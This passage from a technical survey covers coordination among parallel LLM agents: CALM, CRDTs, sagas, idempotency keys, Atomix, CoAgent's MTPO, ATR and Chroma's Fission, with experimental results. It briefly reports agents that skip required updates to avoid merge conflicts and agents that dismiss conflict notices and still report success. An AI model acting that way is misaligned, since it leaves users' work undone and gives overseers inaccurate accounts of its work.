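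A second counter can record withdrawals, and the balance is then 100 plus deposits minus withdrawals. But these counters can't keep the balance from falling below zero. If two agents each withdraw 80 from an account that holds 100, each finds enough money in its own copy. The merged counter contains (80, 80), so both copies agree on a balance of −60. Changing the merge to drop one withdrawal wouldn't help, because it would erase the record of money that an agent may already have paid out.

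The agents can follow the rule by dividing the balance in advance, so that each may withdraw up to 50 without asking the other. An agent that needs 80 must first contact the other and get 30 of its allowance.

### The CALM theorem

The CALM theorem (consistency as logical monotonicity) identifies which computations need such contact. Joseph Hellerstein conjectured it in 2010, and Tom Ameloot, Frank Neven and Jan Van den Bussche later proved a version of it. A computation *P* is monotonic if more input can add to its output but never remove anything from it:

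if *S* ⊆ *T*, then *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*).

According to the theorem, a distributed system can solve a problem consistently without coordination if and only if the problem is monotonic. Coordination here means waiting to learn that no more relevant information is coming. In a monotonic computation, an agent can announce each conclusion as soon as the evidence supports it, because later information can't overturn it. If a conclusion depends on something being absent, the agent has to wait until it knows that thing won't arrive.

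Finding a deadlock is monotonic because once an agent has found a circle of agents waiting for each other, learning that more agents are waiting doesn't change that finding. Checking that a balance covers a withdrawal is not monotonic, because learning of another withdrawal can make the answer wrong.

Renaming net_price works only if no other file still uses the old name, and a new file can break that condition, so the rename needs coordination. Agent A could avoid that coordination by adding price_before_tax and keeping net_price as a second name for the same function. Agent B's report.py would then work after the merge. Removing the old name later would still need coordination, but the team could do that once, when no agent is working on code that might use it.

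### CodeCRDT

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested agents that write code in a shared CRDT document. One agent writes an outline with placeholders, up to five agents fill them in, and another evaluates the result. The agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, built six small web programs, each 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence.

Every copy of the document converged, and no run needed manual merging. If two agents insert text on the same line, the CRDT keeps both insertions in a fixed order, even if the result makes no sense. Pugachev inspected 60 of the 600 runs and estimated semantic conflicts at 5–10%, including duplicate declarations and mismatched types. The estimate is doubtful because the paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones.

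Agents working in parallel produced the simplest program 21.1% faster and the slowest one 39.4% slower. They also wrote up to 189% more code, so the delay doesn't measure only the time spent on coordination. Both modes used the same shared document, so the experiment can't show whether a CRDT works better than worktrees or locks.

CodeCRDT also uses the CRDT to assign work. An agent claims a placeholder by writing its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, it starts work. If two agents write at once, every copy eventually keeps the same name. Pugachev argues that at most one agent can therefore succeed, but this is guaranteed only if the copies agree within 50 milliseconds. In Pugachev's measurements, half of all updates take at least that long, and 5% take 200 milliseconds or more.

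Suppose agents A and B claim the same placeholder. B's claim will eventually win, but the update carrying it takes 200 milliseconds to reach A. After 50 milliseconds A still sees its own name and starts work. B also sees its own name and starts. The copies later agree that B owns the placeholder, but A is already writing the same code. "Nobody else has claimed this" is not monotonic, meaning that a later update can make it false, so a fixed wait can't make it safe to rely on. All updates in CodeCRDT pass through one relay server, which could decide each claim with a compare-and-set, accepting it only if the placeholder is still unclaimed.

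## Undoing changes and holding back those that cannot be undone

Separate copies keep an agent's changes private until the system accepts them, but a room booking, a card payment or an email takes effect during the call. If a later step fails, the system has to reverse the steps that have already taken effect.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which can always be rolled back by deleting the end of it, from the state of the world, which can be only partly rolled back. A database can safely restore old values because its locks stop anyone else from changing them during the transaction. Outside a transaction, other agents and people keep working, so restoring an old value can overwrite their changes.

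Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file after someone else had changed another paragraph. Restoring a saved copy erased the later change every time. A guard that restored the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit left both edits in place. A three-way merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but it could not finish when both edits were on the same line. With Git, undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's there.

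A conditional undo worked better on database rows. It restored the old value only if the row had not changed since the agent's write, which is in effect a compare-and-set used for undoing. Waghmare and Sufi made the later changes before the undo began, so they did not test races during the undo.

They also sorted 536 tools into five classes by how far their effects can be reversed. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

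| Class | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | reading from a database | 333 |
| Restorable | making a Git commit | 31 |
| Compensable at a known cost | creating a database table | 18 |
| Hard to recover | closing a browser tab | 39 |
| Irreversible | running any database update, with no saved copy | 115 |

By this count, 57% of the tools that change anything are irreversible. But the labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, agreed with only 75, and chose a more severe class for most of the rest. The right class can also depend on circumstances. For example, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and from a rich text editor in none of the three.

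### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with transactions that run for hours or days and make everyone else wait for their locks. They proposed dividing such a transaction into a saga, a chain of short transactions *T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T*<sub>n</sub> that each commit separately and release their locks. Each step has a compensation *C*<sub>i</sub>, an action that reverses its effect. The system guarantees that it will run either the whole chain or

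*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>j</sub>, *C*<sub>j</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>.

If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight.

A compensation undoes the effect of a step without restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations. The agent's booking raises the count to 41, and another customer's raises it to 42. To undo the agent's booking, the compensation subtracts one, leaving 41. Restoring the original 40 would lose the other customer's reservation.

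Compensations can fail too, for instance because of a bug, and the saga can then neither finish nor abort. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest supplying a second version of the code or calling in a person. They suggest compensating for a letter already sent with a second letter explaining the problem, and for a cheque with a stop-payment order. A transaction that fires a missile may have no compensation. If every step will eventually succeed when retried, the system can save its progress and continue forward after a crash, without using compensations.

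In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, programmers write the compensations in advance. An agent that chooses its steps as it goes must get them another way. According to *POLAR* (2026), the operations system STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, and an undo agent reverses those actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory and state, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

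### What others see before the undo

Each step of a saga commits at once, so other agents can see it and act on it before the saga has finished. Suppose two agents are booking trips for different travelers:

1. Agent A reserves the last seat on a flight.
2. Agent B finds the flight full and buys a non-refundable train ticket.
3. Agent A can't find a hotel, so its saga cancels the seat.

The compensation worked, but agent B's traveler has a train ticket while the seat stays empty. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, agent B would have got the seat. Each database treated the reservation as a finished transaction, so agent B in effect made a dirty read, even if every database was serializable.

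Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that sagas may see each other's partial results and that the component that runs them has no concurrency control. They recommend designing the data so that every intermediate state makes sense. For example, if one step withdraws money and a later one deposits it elsewhere, an audit between the two will find money missing. The saga should therefore record the amount in a table of funds in transit, and the audit has to include that table.

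If agent B makes a purchase that relies on agent A's reservation, undoing A's work doesn't undo the purchase, because the saga doesn't record who relied on the reservation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem, since compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with the other agents when their actions interleave.

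### A payment whose reply is lost

Before a system can retry or undo an action, it has to know whether the action happened. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, describes three ways a request to a payment service can fail. The connection may never open, it may break while the service is working, or it may break after the service has finished but before the reply arrives. In the last case, the customer has paid but the agent sees an error.

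An idempotency key makes it safe to try again. It is a unique identifier that the caller attaches to one operation:

1. The agent's tool asks the service to charge a card 80 euros and sends the key "order-512".
2. The service charges the card and stores the result under that key.
3. The connection breaks, and the reply is lost.
4. The tool sends the request again with the same key.
5. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without charging the card again.

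Every retry of an operation has to use the same key. A model that writes the request again may invent a new key, so it is safer for the tool layer to create and store the key. Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause the same problem, so *ACRFence* (2026) logs irreversible calls and returns the recorded reply when the restored agent repeats one. Two agents that pay the same invoice with different keys will also pay it twice. Deriving the key from the invoice number prevents this.

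Protocols for agents don't always require keys. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout protocol that requires a key for every change in its web version but makes the key optional in its MCP version. In a draft of another protocol, the service adds a cost to a running total before it replies, so a retry after a lost reply can add the cost twice. The proposed repair records the key, the cost and the result in one atomic step.

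According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), retrying a call without an idempotency key is safe only if there is evidence that the first call never ran, the call is idempotent, or something removes duplicates. Actions that undo earlier changes need the same care, since subtracting a reservation twice would also remove someone else's.

### How Atomix decides when an effect may become final

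A key prevents a second email, but the first one may already have been a mistake. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system that holds such actions back until the rest of the task is settled. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix treats an action according to its class:

- **Reversible** actions, such as the reservations, run immediately. If the transaction aborts, Atomix compensates for them in reverse order.
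- **Bufferable** actions, such as writes to local files, wait in a private staging area. Atomix applies them on commit and discards them on abort.
- **Irreversible** actions, such as emails and money transfers, wait at the tool layer. The agent receives a reply that the email is in the queue, but Atomix sends it only on commit.

The transaction goes through these steps:

1. An adapter, a small program around each tool, records what the agent reads and what its actions may change.
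2. When every call has finished, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agents) seals the transaction. From then on, any further read or action causes an abort.
3. The transaction waits until no earlier work on the same items can still arrive.
4. Atomix checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, it aborts the transaction and tries again.
5. Otherwise it commits. The reservations become final and the email goes out.

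Step 3 depends on epochs, numbers from a counter that only goes up. Let *R*(*T*) be all the items that transaction *T* has read or may change, and *e*(*T*) the highest epoch among its reads and actions. Each item *r* has a frontier, which the orchestrator raises to *e* only after every transaction on *r* with an epoch below *e* has committed or aborted. Transaction *T* may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*).

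Suppose agent A is cancelling an order in epoch 5 while agent B is changing its delivery address in epoch 8. B finishes first, but the order's frontier is at 5, so B's transaction waits. A's transaction commits, and the orchestrator raises the frontier to 8. B's copy of the order is now out of date, so Atomix aborts B's transaction without sending the queued email that confirms the new address. B then starts again with the cancelled order.

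Atomix only partly solves the problem of the last seat. A reservation is visible to the airline and its other customers as soon as the agent makes it. Mohammadi and colleagues state that Atomix protects its agents from such dirty reads, but the published algorithm raises an item's version only on commit. If agent A's reservation is cancelled, the version stays the same, so agent B's outdated information that the flight is full appears to pass the check. Raising the version after a compensation as well would prevent this.

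### What the Atomix tests found

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with their own simplified versions of other methods. Checkpoint replay restores a workflow's saved state after a fault and runs the workflow again. Try-confirm-cancel requires each tool to offer a provisional action that the system later confirms or cancels.

| Method | Shop tasks completed cleanly | Invalid emails sent, of 500 | Combined test, clean runs |
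|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 | 25% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 | 63% |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 3% | 0 | 24% |
| Saga | 7% | 400 | 24% |
| Version checks with retry | 7% | not tested | 62% |
| No protection | 0% | 500 | 17% |

The first test used 30 tasks from the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a lost reply. To count as a clean success, a task also had to leave no duplicates or half-finished changes. At this fault rate, a task with ten calls has only a 3% chance of avoiding faults entirely, which helps to explain the low scores. Atomix and checkpoint replay differed by a single task, and a larger comparison at a 10% fault rate (58.8% against 53.5% in 114 runs) also showed no clear difference between them.

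The large lead over the other methods may not carry over to ordinary use. When faults came in bursts, at about 12% of calls, Atomix completed 67% of tasks and the agent with no protection completed 60%. It is also unclear which part of Atomix helps. On τ-bench, its advantage came from cases with lost replies, and the methods performed about the same on duplicate requests. The reverse was true in a synthetic test. Removing only the frontiers lowered the τ-bench score from 57% to 3%, which is hard to explain because these tasks ran mostly in sequence, so the frontiers should have had little effect.

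The email result is more convincing. Each of 500 transactions included an email and then aborted, for one of five reasons such as a tool failure or a stale read. Atomix sent none of these emails, and in a separate check it sent all 500 it should have sent. Two other methods did equally well because they also held the email back. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix is easier to set up because it needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 to 50.

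In the contention test, four agents tried to cancel the same order or change its address. Without protection, runs averaged about five violations each, and locking each call separately made almost no difference. Atomix had no violations in 100 runs. A lock on the whole workflow also prevented them, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average, compared with zero for Atomix. Plain version checks prevented them too, by rejecting outdated writes. Atomix includes the same kind of check, and without it the violations returned, at 4.87 per run. In this test, the frontiers did not measurably improve correctness beyond what version checks provide.

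The zero wait is also specific to that test. In the combined test, agents faced contention, faults and irreversible confirmations together. When a real model (GPT-4o-mini) planned between the read and the write, Atomix waited 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 for the workflow lock. In the main version of this test, Atomix, try-confirm-cancel, version checks and the workflow lock had statistically indistinguishable results, while sagas and checkpoint replay did much worse.

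### What Atomix has to trust

Atomix protects only calls that go through its adapters, and it relies on their declarations being correct. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced one adapter error at a time and ran 200 trials with each. When an adapter named too few of the items a call touched, 66 violations followed. A wrong class released 17 irreversible actions, and a missing compensation left 35 effects in place, though with an alert. Naming too many items was safe but makes agents wait unnecessarily. Given how often Sufi disagreed with the draft labels for real tools, wrong classes seem likely in practice.

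The orchestrator must also raise the frontiers correctly. When it raised them too early, all 200 trials committed out of order, and when it never raised them, all 200 stalled. Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense, so in one test it committed all 22 invalid transactions until the researchers added a separate check.

Holding actions back has limits. If a transaction contains two emails, the first may go out and the second may fail. If an agent needs the result of a transfer to choose its next step, knowing that the transfer is queued is not enough, so the transaction has to end there. The prototype runs in a single process and has not been tested across several machines.

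### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of planning agents. Each step has a compensating action, and a graph records which steps depend on which. If a flight booking fails, the system uses the graph to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings that depended on it. Separate agents with short contexts check the plans, because a model that has been replanning for a while may no longer take earlier constraints into account.

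The tests used four planning problems, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Claude 3.7 left the oven unattended and moved dinner past its deadline, although the instructions ruled out both. In a wedding problem that involved a traffic accident, Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM responded correctly, but they also say OpenAI's o1 found a workable schedule. They give individual examples without success rates, and no two agents wrote to the same data at once.

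SagaLLM therefore offers a way to clean up after a failed workflow, but it has not been shown to protect workflows from each other. Its requirements include serializable results, yet its design relaxes isolation, and the paper describes no locks or version checks that would provide them. Its dependency graph covers only the steps of one workflow, so if agent A cancelled the last seat, the graph would not include the train ticket that agent B had bought in another workflow.

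## Telling agents about conflicts so that they repair their own work

When two transactions conflict, a database can only make one wait or abort it and run it again, because a transaction's code can't determine whether a change matters to it or repair what it has already done. A language model can do both to some extent. CoAgent, a tool layer built by Lyu and colleagues, uses this ability to let agents work at the same time without locks. When one agent changes something that another has read, CoAgent adds a notice to the second agent's context, and that agent decides what to do.

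An agent that is told about a conflict often doesn't have to do anything. If another agent adds a log entry to a file that the first agent scanned at the start, a version check on everything the first agent has read would reject its next write, but the agent can see that its plan doesn't depend on the new line. If the change does matter, the agent can redo only the steps that relied on the old value. On the Kubernetes cluster, for example, the canary agent had copied a bad image into geo-canary. Once it learns that geo has a new image, it can correct that one field and keep the rest of the deployment.

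### Why notifying everyone can loop forever

In the simplest design, every agent writes directly to the shared state, and the tool layer notifies every other agent that has read the changed item. Lyu and colleagues show with two tasks why this isn't enough. Agent A has to set *x* to *y*/2, and agent B has to set *y* to *x*/2. Suppose both values start at 16. If A goes first, the result is *x* = 8 and *y* = 4. If B goes first, it is *x* = 4 and *y* = 8. If they work at the same time, the following happens:

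| Step | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents read 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Each writes half of what it read | 8 | 8 |
| Each learns of the other's write and corrects its own | 4 | 4 |
| Each learns of the other's correction and corrects again | 2 | 2 |

Every correction triggers another notice, so the agents are in a livelock. Taking turns wouldn't help. If A sets *x* to 8, B then sets *y* to 4, A sets *x* to 2, and so on. Both agents respond sensibly to each notice, but because notices travel in both directions, neither ever has a settled value to work from.

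Notifying every agent involved in a conflict can also do damage without causing a loop. In an experiment from *Global Coherence* (2026), agents matched terms across several vocabularies, and each agent saw only one pair. The software found 9 conflicts that no agent could see from its own pair, and it reported each one to every agent involved. Each agent then removed its own link, for a total of 47 removals when 9 well-chosen ones would have been enough. The average F1 score, a measure of the matches' accuracy, fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

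### MTPO: an order fixed at launch

CoAgent's protocol, MTPO (Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order), gives each agent a rank when it starts. The final state must match what the agents would have produced by running one at a time in order of rank. In the halving example, suppose A has rank 1 and B has rank 2. Both read 16 and write 8. B receives a notice that *x* is now 8, so it changes *y* to 4. A receives no notice about *y*, because B ranks after A. The run ends with *x* = 8 and *y* = 4, as if A had finished before B started.

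When an agent reads an item, it sees its own changes and those made so far by lower-ranked agents, but not those made by higher-ranked agents. If B had already set *y* to 8 when A read it, A would still have received 16. For files and simple records, the tool layer keeps a copy after every write and returns the one that the agent should see. It can't copy a set of running programs, but it can record the output of the command that lists them and return an earlier recording. An arbitrary database query may have to run on the live database. In that case, the tool layer undoes the writes by higher-ranked agents, runs the query, and notifies those agents so that they can decide whether to repeat their writes.

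A live cluster has nowhere to hold writes back, so they take effect immediately, possibly out of order. Suppose a balance is 100, the agent with rank 1 has to double it, and the agent with rank 2 has to add 100. In rank order, the result is 300.

1. The rank 2 agent acts first and raises the balance to 200.
2. The rank 1 agent's doubling arrives late.
3. The tool layer undoes the addition, which returns the balance to 100.
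4. It doubles the balance to 200 and then adds 100 again, giving 300.

Doubling the 200 directly would have given 400, the result of the opposite order. If the rank 2 agent had instead made a blind write that set the balance to 500, the tool layer would record the doubling but never apply it, because the 500 would replace the result.

Reordering depends on being able to undo each write, so every tool that changes something first saves what it needs to undo the change. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first exports the database's structure and contents. If an action can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment, the tool layer refuses the call until every agent with a lower rank has committed, and then notifies the agent that it may proceed. This is similar to the frontiers in Atomix and has the same drawback, which is that a stalled agent delays these actions for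 every agent with a higher rank.

Notices travel only from lower ranks to higher ones. The tool layer delivers them before the receiver's next round of inference, and a notice can reopen the work of an agent that had already finished. The live state is provisional until all the agents have finished and dealt with their notices. Someone who checked the balance between steps 3 and 4 would have found that the addition had disappeared.

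### Why the result matches a serial run

To show that the result is serializable, Lyu and colleagues compare the actual run with an imaginary one in which every read and write happens exactly once, in order of its agent's rank, and every read returns the correct value for its place in that order.

The two runs leave the same final state. The writes match because the tool layer has undone and reapplied any that arrived out of order. The reads match because any agent that read an outdated value later received the right one and redid exactly the work that depended on the outdated value. The agent therefore ended up where it would have been if it had read the right value at the start. In the imaginary run, every arrow in the precedence graph points from a lower rank to a higher rank, so the graph has no cycles and the run is serializable in order of rank.

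On the cluster, the cycle consisted of two read-write arrows. If the repair agent has the lower rank, one of them points the wrong way, because the canary agent read geo's image before the repair agent replaced it. Once the canary agent has corrected geo-canary, none of its work depends on the old image, so that arrow no longer counts.

This proof makes three assumptions about the agents:

- Each agent would complete its task if it ran alone from a suitable starting state.
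- Agents touch shared state only through tools that correctly declare what they read and change, and they take in each notice before acting again.
- An agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether the change matters, and repairs exactly the work that it affects.

Database theory makes similar assumptions about programs in the first two cases. The third is new and makes the guarantee depend on a model's judgement.

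### Five protocols on ten conflicting workloads

Lyu and colleagues tested MTPO on five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab. The original tasks never conflict, so they wrote a second task to conflict with each one. They ran every pair ten times under each of five protocols, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, for both agents. A trial passed if its final state met handwritten conditions based on running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

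| Protocol | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1 | 1 | no time saved |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | only 13% of trials passed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | well above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| MTPO | 1.4 | 1.15 | about 5% of trials failed through a misjudged notice |

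Two agents could at best double the speed, but the tasks in a pair differed in length, so even agents that ran without coordination were only about 50% faster. MTPO kept most of that gain. Locking and optimistic control also made most runs correct, but waiting and repeated work used up nearly all the time saved by running in parallel. On the worst workload, optimistic control used 2.33 times as many tokens as a serial run.

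The experiment used pairs of tasks designed to conflict. When conflicts are rare, locks seldom make an agent wait and version checks seldom reject anything, so the differences between methods should be much smaller. The experiment also can't show how MTPO performs with more than two agents, or how much the results depend on the model.

Lyu and colleagues used their own versions of the rival protocols, and both could be improved. Under their two-phase locking, agents took read locks first and tried to upgrade them later, which is how the two deposits deadlocked. After a deadlock, the system cleared the losing agent's context, so the agent had to start from nothing. Under optimistic control, a rejected agent also started again, without learning which item had changed. STORM shows a rejected agent the current text and lets it correct its edit. An agent treated this way would lose less work,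 although it would be repairing its own work much as CoAgent's agents do.

### The Kubernetes case, timed

The canary and repair tasks were one of the ten pairs, and Lyu and colleagues published a timed run of them under each protocol.

| Protocol | Time | Image on geo-canary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | bad |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | correct |
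| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | correct |
| MTPO | 32.8 s | correct |

With locks, the two agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system aborted the canary agent, which could restart only after the repair agent committed. With optimistic control, the canary agent finished its work but failed validation, because it had begun by listing the whole cluster and the repair agent had since changed three deployments. The canary agent lost about 32 seconds of work.

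Under MTPO, the repair agent corrected geo's image at 15.7 seconds, and CoAgent sent the canary agent a notice with the new value. The canary agent read geo again, concluded that only the image on its deployment was wrong, and replaced it. It finished this fix 6.4 seconds after the change to geo, while the abort and rerun under optimistic control took about 29 seconds. The MTPO run used 1.2 times as many tokens as the serial run.

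In this run the repair agent had the lower rank, which made the canary agent's decision fairly easy. With the ranks reversed, the repair agent would instead have received a notice that a new deployment had appeared. If it had dismissed the notice, as it dismissed geo-canary in the uncoordinated run, the bad image would have stayed in place under MTPO too.

### Do agents meet the assumptions?

In a separate test on 71 AIOpsLab tasks, with the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro and no competing agent, CoAgent's worker passed 63 and an agent with an ordinary command line passed 45. Good tools evidently help, but CoAgent's worker still failed 8 tasks for reasons unrelated to concurrency. Taking turns may not be enough either. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate requests that affected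 the same code. When the agents worked one after the other, the final code satisfied both requests in only about half of the cases. The other results would still count as serializable, because the agents never ran at the same time.

To meet the second assumption, CoAgent removes the agents' unrestricted access to the command line, because the tool layer can't determine what a command reads or changes. A worker that lacks a tool asks another agent, the ToolSmith, to build one. The ToolSmith may inspect the system but not change it. It declares what each tool reads and writes, and adds the undo step. Over the 71 tasks, it built 25 tools, half of them within the first 13 tasks. Twelve made changes, and each of those had a working undo step.

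But the ToolSmith is itself a language model, and Lyu and colleagues give no error rate for its declarations. The tests with faulty Atomix adapters showed that such errors matter. MTPO also can't detect changes made by people or programs that bypass CoAgent.

MTPO covers text that agents reuse from earlier in the conversation, because it records what each agent has read. It also delivers notices reliably, because the tool layer attaches them to tool results. By contrast, when Mediratta and colleagues gave some agents a message channel to check for themselves, those agents often read messages late or not at all.

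The third assumption is the weakest. In 5 of the 100 MTPO trials, an agent wrongly decided that the notice it received didn't matter. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If each notice carries an independent 5% risk, a run with ten notices has a 40% chance of at least one mistake. With ten agents and one notice for each pair, there would be 45 notices and a 90% chance of a mistake. The mistakes are also silent, because an agent that has dismissed a notice goes on to report success. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer of them.

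Other experiments suggest that the content of the notice matters a great deal. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) had agents answer questions from a set of files, and changed a relevant file just after the agent had read it. They compared a bare alert that the file had changed, a tool that showed the old and new text side by side, and their own system, Concord. Concord corrects the outdated text in the agent's context, or removes it and makes the agent read the file again. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40.

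| Model | No notice | Bare alert | Old and new text | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The bare alert worked when it prompted the agent to reread the file. In the GLM runs, agents that reread it after an alert answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases. Showing both versions worked better, but it used 45% to 77% more tokens than the alert and still left 2 to 9 wrong answers out of 40. MTPO's notices most resemble this middle option because they include the new value. Concord got its perfect score on a narrow task in which the agents had no earlier actions to repair. It doesn't correct plans or summaries that the agent has already based on the old text.

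*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) found that vague warnings did not help. One agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents and renamed it, while another wrote code that added up invoices. When the second agent was warned only that a teammate might be editing the file, all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 still failed. When it was told the exact new format before it started, all 15 succeeded. Muku acknowledges that the two messages differed in timing as well as detail. Detail probably mattered more, since a short message about a finished change was enough to fix most of Xia and colleagues' runs.

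Muku concludes that planning the work is better than warning agents about conflicts, because a warning usually arrives after the agent has written the conflicting code. CoAgent accepts late warnings and relies on agents to repair their work. Planning avoids the repair but requires someone to know beforehand which files and interfaces each task will touch. In Muku's tests, the researcher supplied that information by hand.

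An agent can also read a notice and later return to the old value, which is still in its context. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of 2,048 operations and asked for the current state of one item. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both answered all 40 correctly when given only the final state. One notice is far easier to follow than 2,048 dependent operations, but an agent that runs for days could collect many notices. Agents also do poorly when they get no notice of a change. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that agents working at a command line often saw evidence of a change but failed to identify the cause and revise their approach. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes models that kept repeating the same tool calls after the situation had changed.

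### Checking written conditions instead

For some actions, software can check whether a change matters. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes ATR, a system that records the conditions behind a pending action so that a program can check them. In the paper's example, an agent proposes a refund of 80 pounds when its limit is 100, and then waits for approval. If the limit falls to 90, ATR lets the refund proceed because it is still within the limit. If the limit falls to 50, or another worker has already paid the refund, ATR blocks it. An ordinary version check would have rejected the refund in all three cases.

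ATR made the right decision in all 210,000 test runs, but the runs repeated only 15 cases, for which the developers had written both the conditions and the correct answers. It fails when a condition isn't linked to the data it depends on. When the researchers removed 10% of the critical links at random, ATR allowed about 10% of the unsafe actions. It also doesn't put agents in order or repair anything that has already happened. It would suit payments and permissions, where the rules are few and known in advance, better than open-ended work such as programming. A system could use written conditions for irreversible actions and the model's judgement for the rest.

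### Fission: keeping finished work without all-or-nothing commits

Chroma, which makes a search database, has chosen to weaken the guarantee instead. In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, Escriva describes how Chroma's product Foundation uses many agents to build a wiki from company data and records of coding sessions. Each agent takes a batch of material, searches for relevant pages, reads them and updates some, which can take several minutes. This is Chroma's account of its own system, and it compares Fission only with Chroma's earlier prototypes.

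An early version used Git to combine the agents' changes. Escriva classifies eight cases in which an agent dropped its update. In three, the agent gave up after repeated conflicts, and in four, because someone else had changed the page since the agent last read it. The update was unnecessary in only one case. One agent wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update."

Chroma's replacement, a protocol called Fission, uses locks. An agent takes an exclusive lock on a page when it first reads it, though not on every page that appears in its search results. A prototype with separate read and write locks interrupted agents more often. Fission prevents deadlock with an established method called wound-wait, which gives priority to the batch that arrived first:

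1. If an agent needs a page that an older batch has locked, it waits.
2. If it needs a page that a younger batch has locked, the system interrupts the younger batch, which releases its locks.
3. The interrupted batch starts again and keeps its original arrival time, so it gains priority as older batches finish.

An agent only waits for an older batch, so a circle of waiting agents can't form. When an agent is interrupted, Fission keeps every page it has finished, whereas a database would discard an interrupted transaction's changes. The agent then works out what remains on its second attempt. In one case, an agent noticed that a page already had the section it was about to add, and confirmed this from the list of sources. According to Escriva, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was capable enough for this when another model handled the searches.

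Each page changes atomically, but a batch of changes across pages doesn't. Suppose an agent is interrupted while moving a passage from one page to another. Readers will temporarily see the passage twice if the agent added the new copy first, or not at all if it deleted the old one first. Escriva reports that agents with a to-do list usually make their changes in a safe order and that the remaining anomalies all appear harmless, but gives no count of them.

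That may well be true of a wiki, where a correct edit to one page is useful even if the rest of the batch never arrives, but not of a bank transfer, where stopping after the first of two steps creates or destroys money. Fission's locks also make agents wait while others run inference, a delay that CoAgent was designed to avoid. But Fission doesn't need undo steps or declarations of what each tool reads and changes.

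## Consensus: agreeing on one order when machines fail

Lock tables, version numbers and CoAgent's ranks all rely on one place that determines which operation came first. If that place is a single machine, a crash stops every agent. Copies on several machines can keep the service running, but the copies must all apply the same operations in the same order, even when machines crash and messages arrive late. A consensus protocol achieves this. (CRDTs avoid the problem, because their copies agree whatever order the changes arrive in.)

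### Split-brain and overlapping majorities

Suppose two machines each hold a copy of a lock table. The leader grants locks, and the other machine takes over if the leader fails. If the network between them breaks, the second machine receives nothing from the leader and takes over, even though the leader is still running. Agent A then gets the deployment lock from one machine, and agent B gets the same lock from the other. When two leaders both accept writes like this, it is called split-brain.

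The usual protection is to let a decision count only after a majority of the machines has stored it. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one machine, so the two sides of a split network can't both have a majority.

This overlap determines how many machines are needed. If *f* of *n* machines may crash, the system can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies. Two groups of that size are certain to overlap only if 2(*n* − *f*) > *n*, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. Three machines tolerate one crash and five tolerate two. Six still tolerate only two, because a majority of six is four.

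A system needs more machines if faulty ones can behave arbitrarily, such as by sending false messages, which researchers call Byzantine faults. The overlap must then contain at least *f* + 1 machines so that at least one of them is honest, which raises the minimum number of machines in the system to 3*f* + 1.

### One term of Raft

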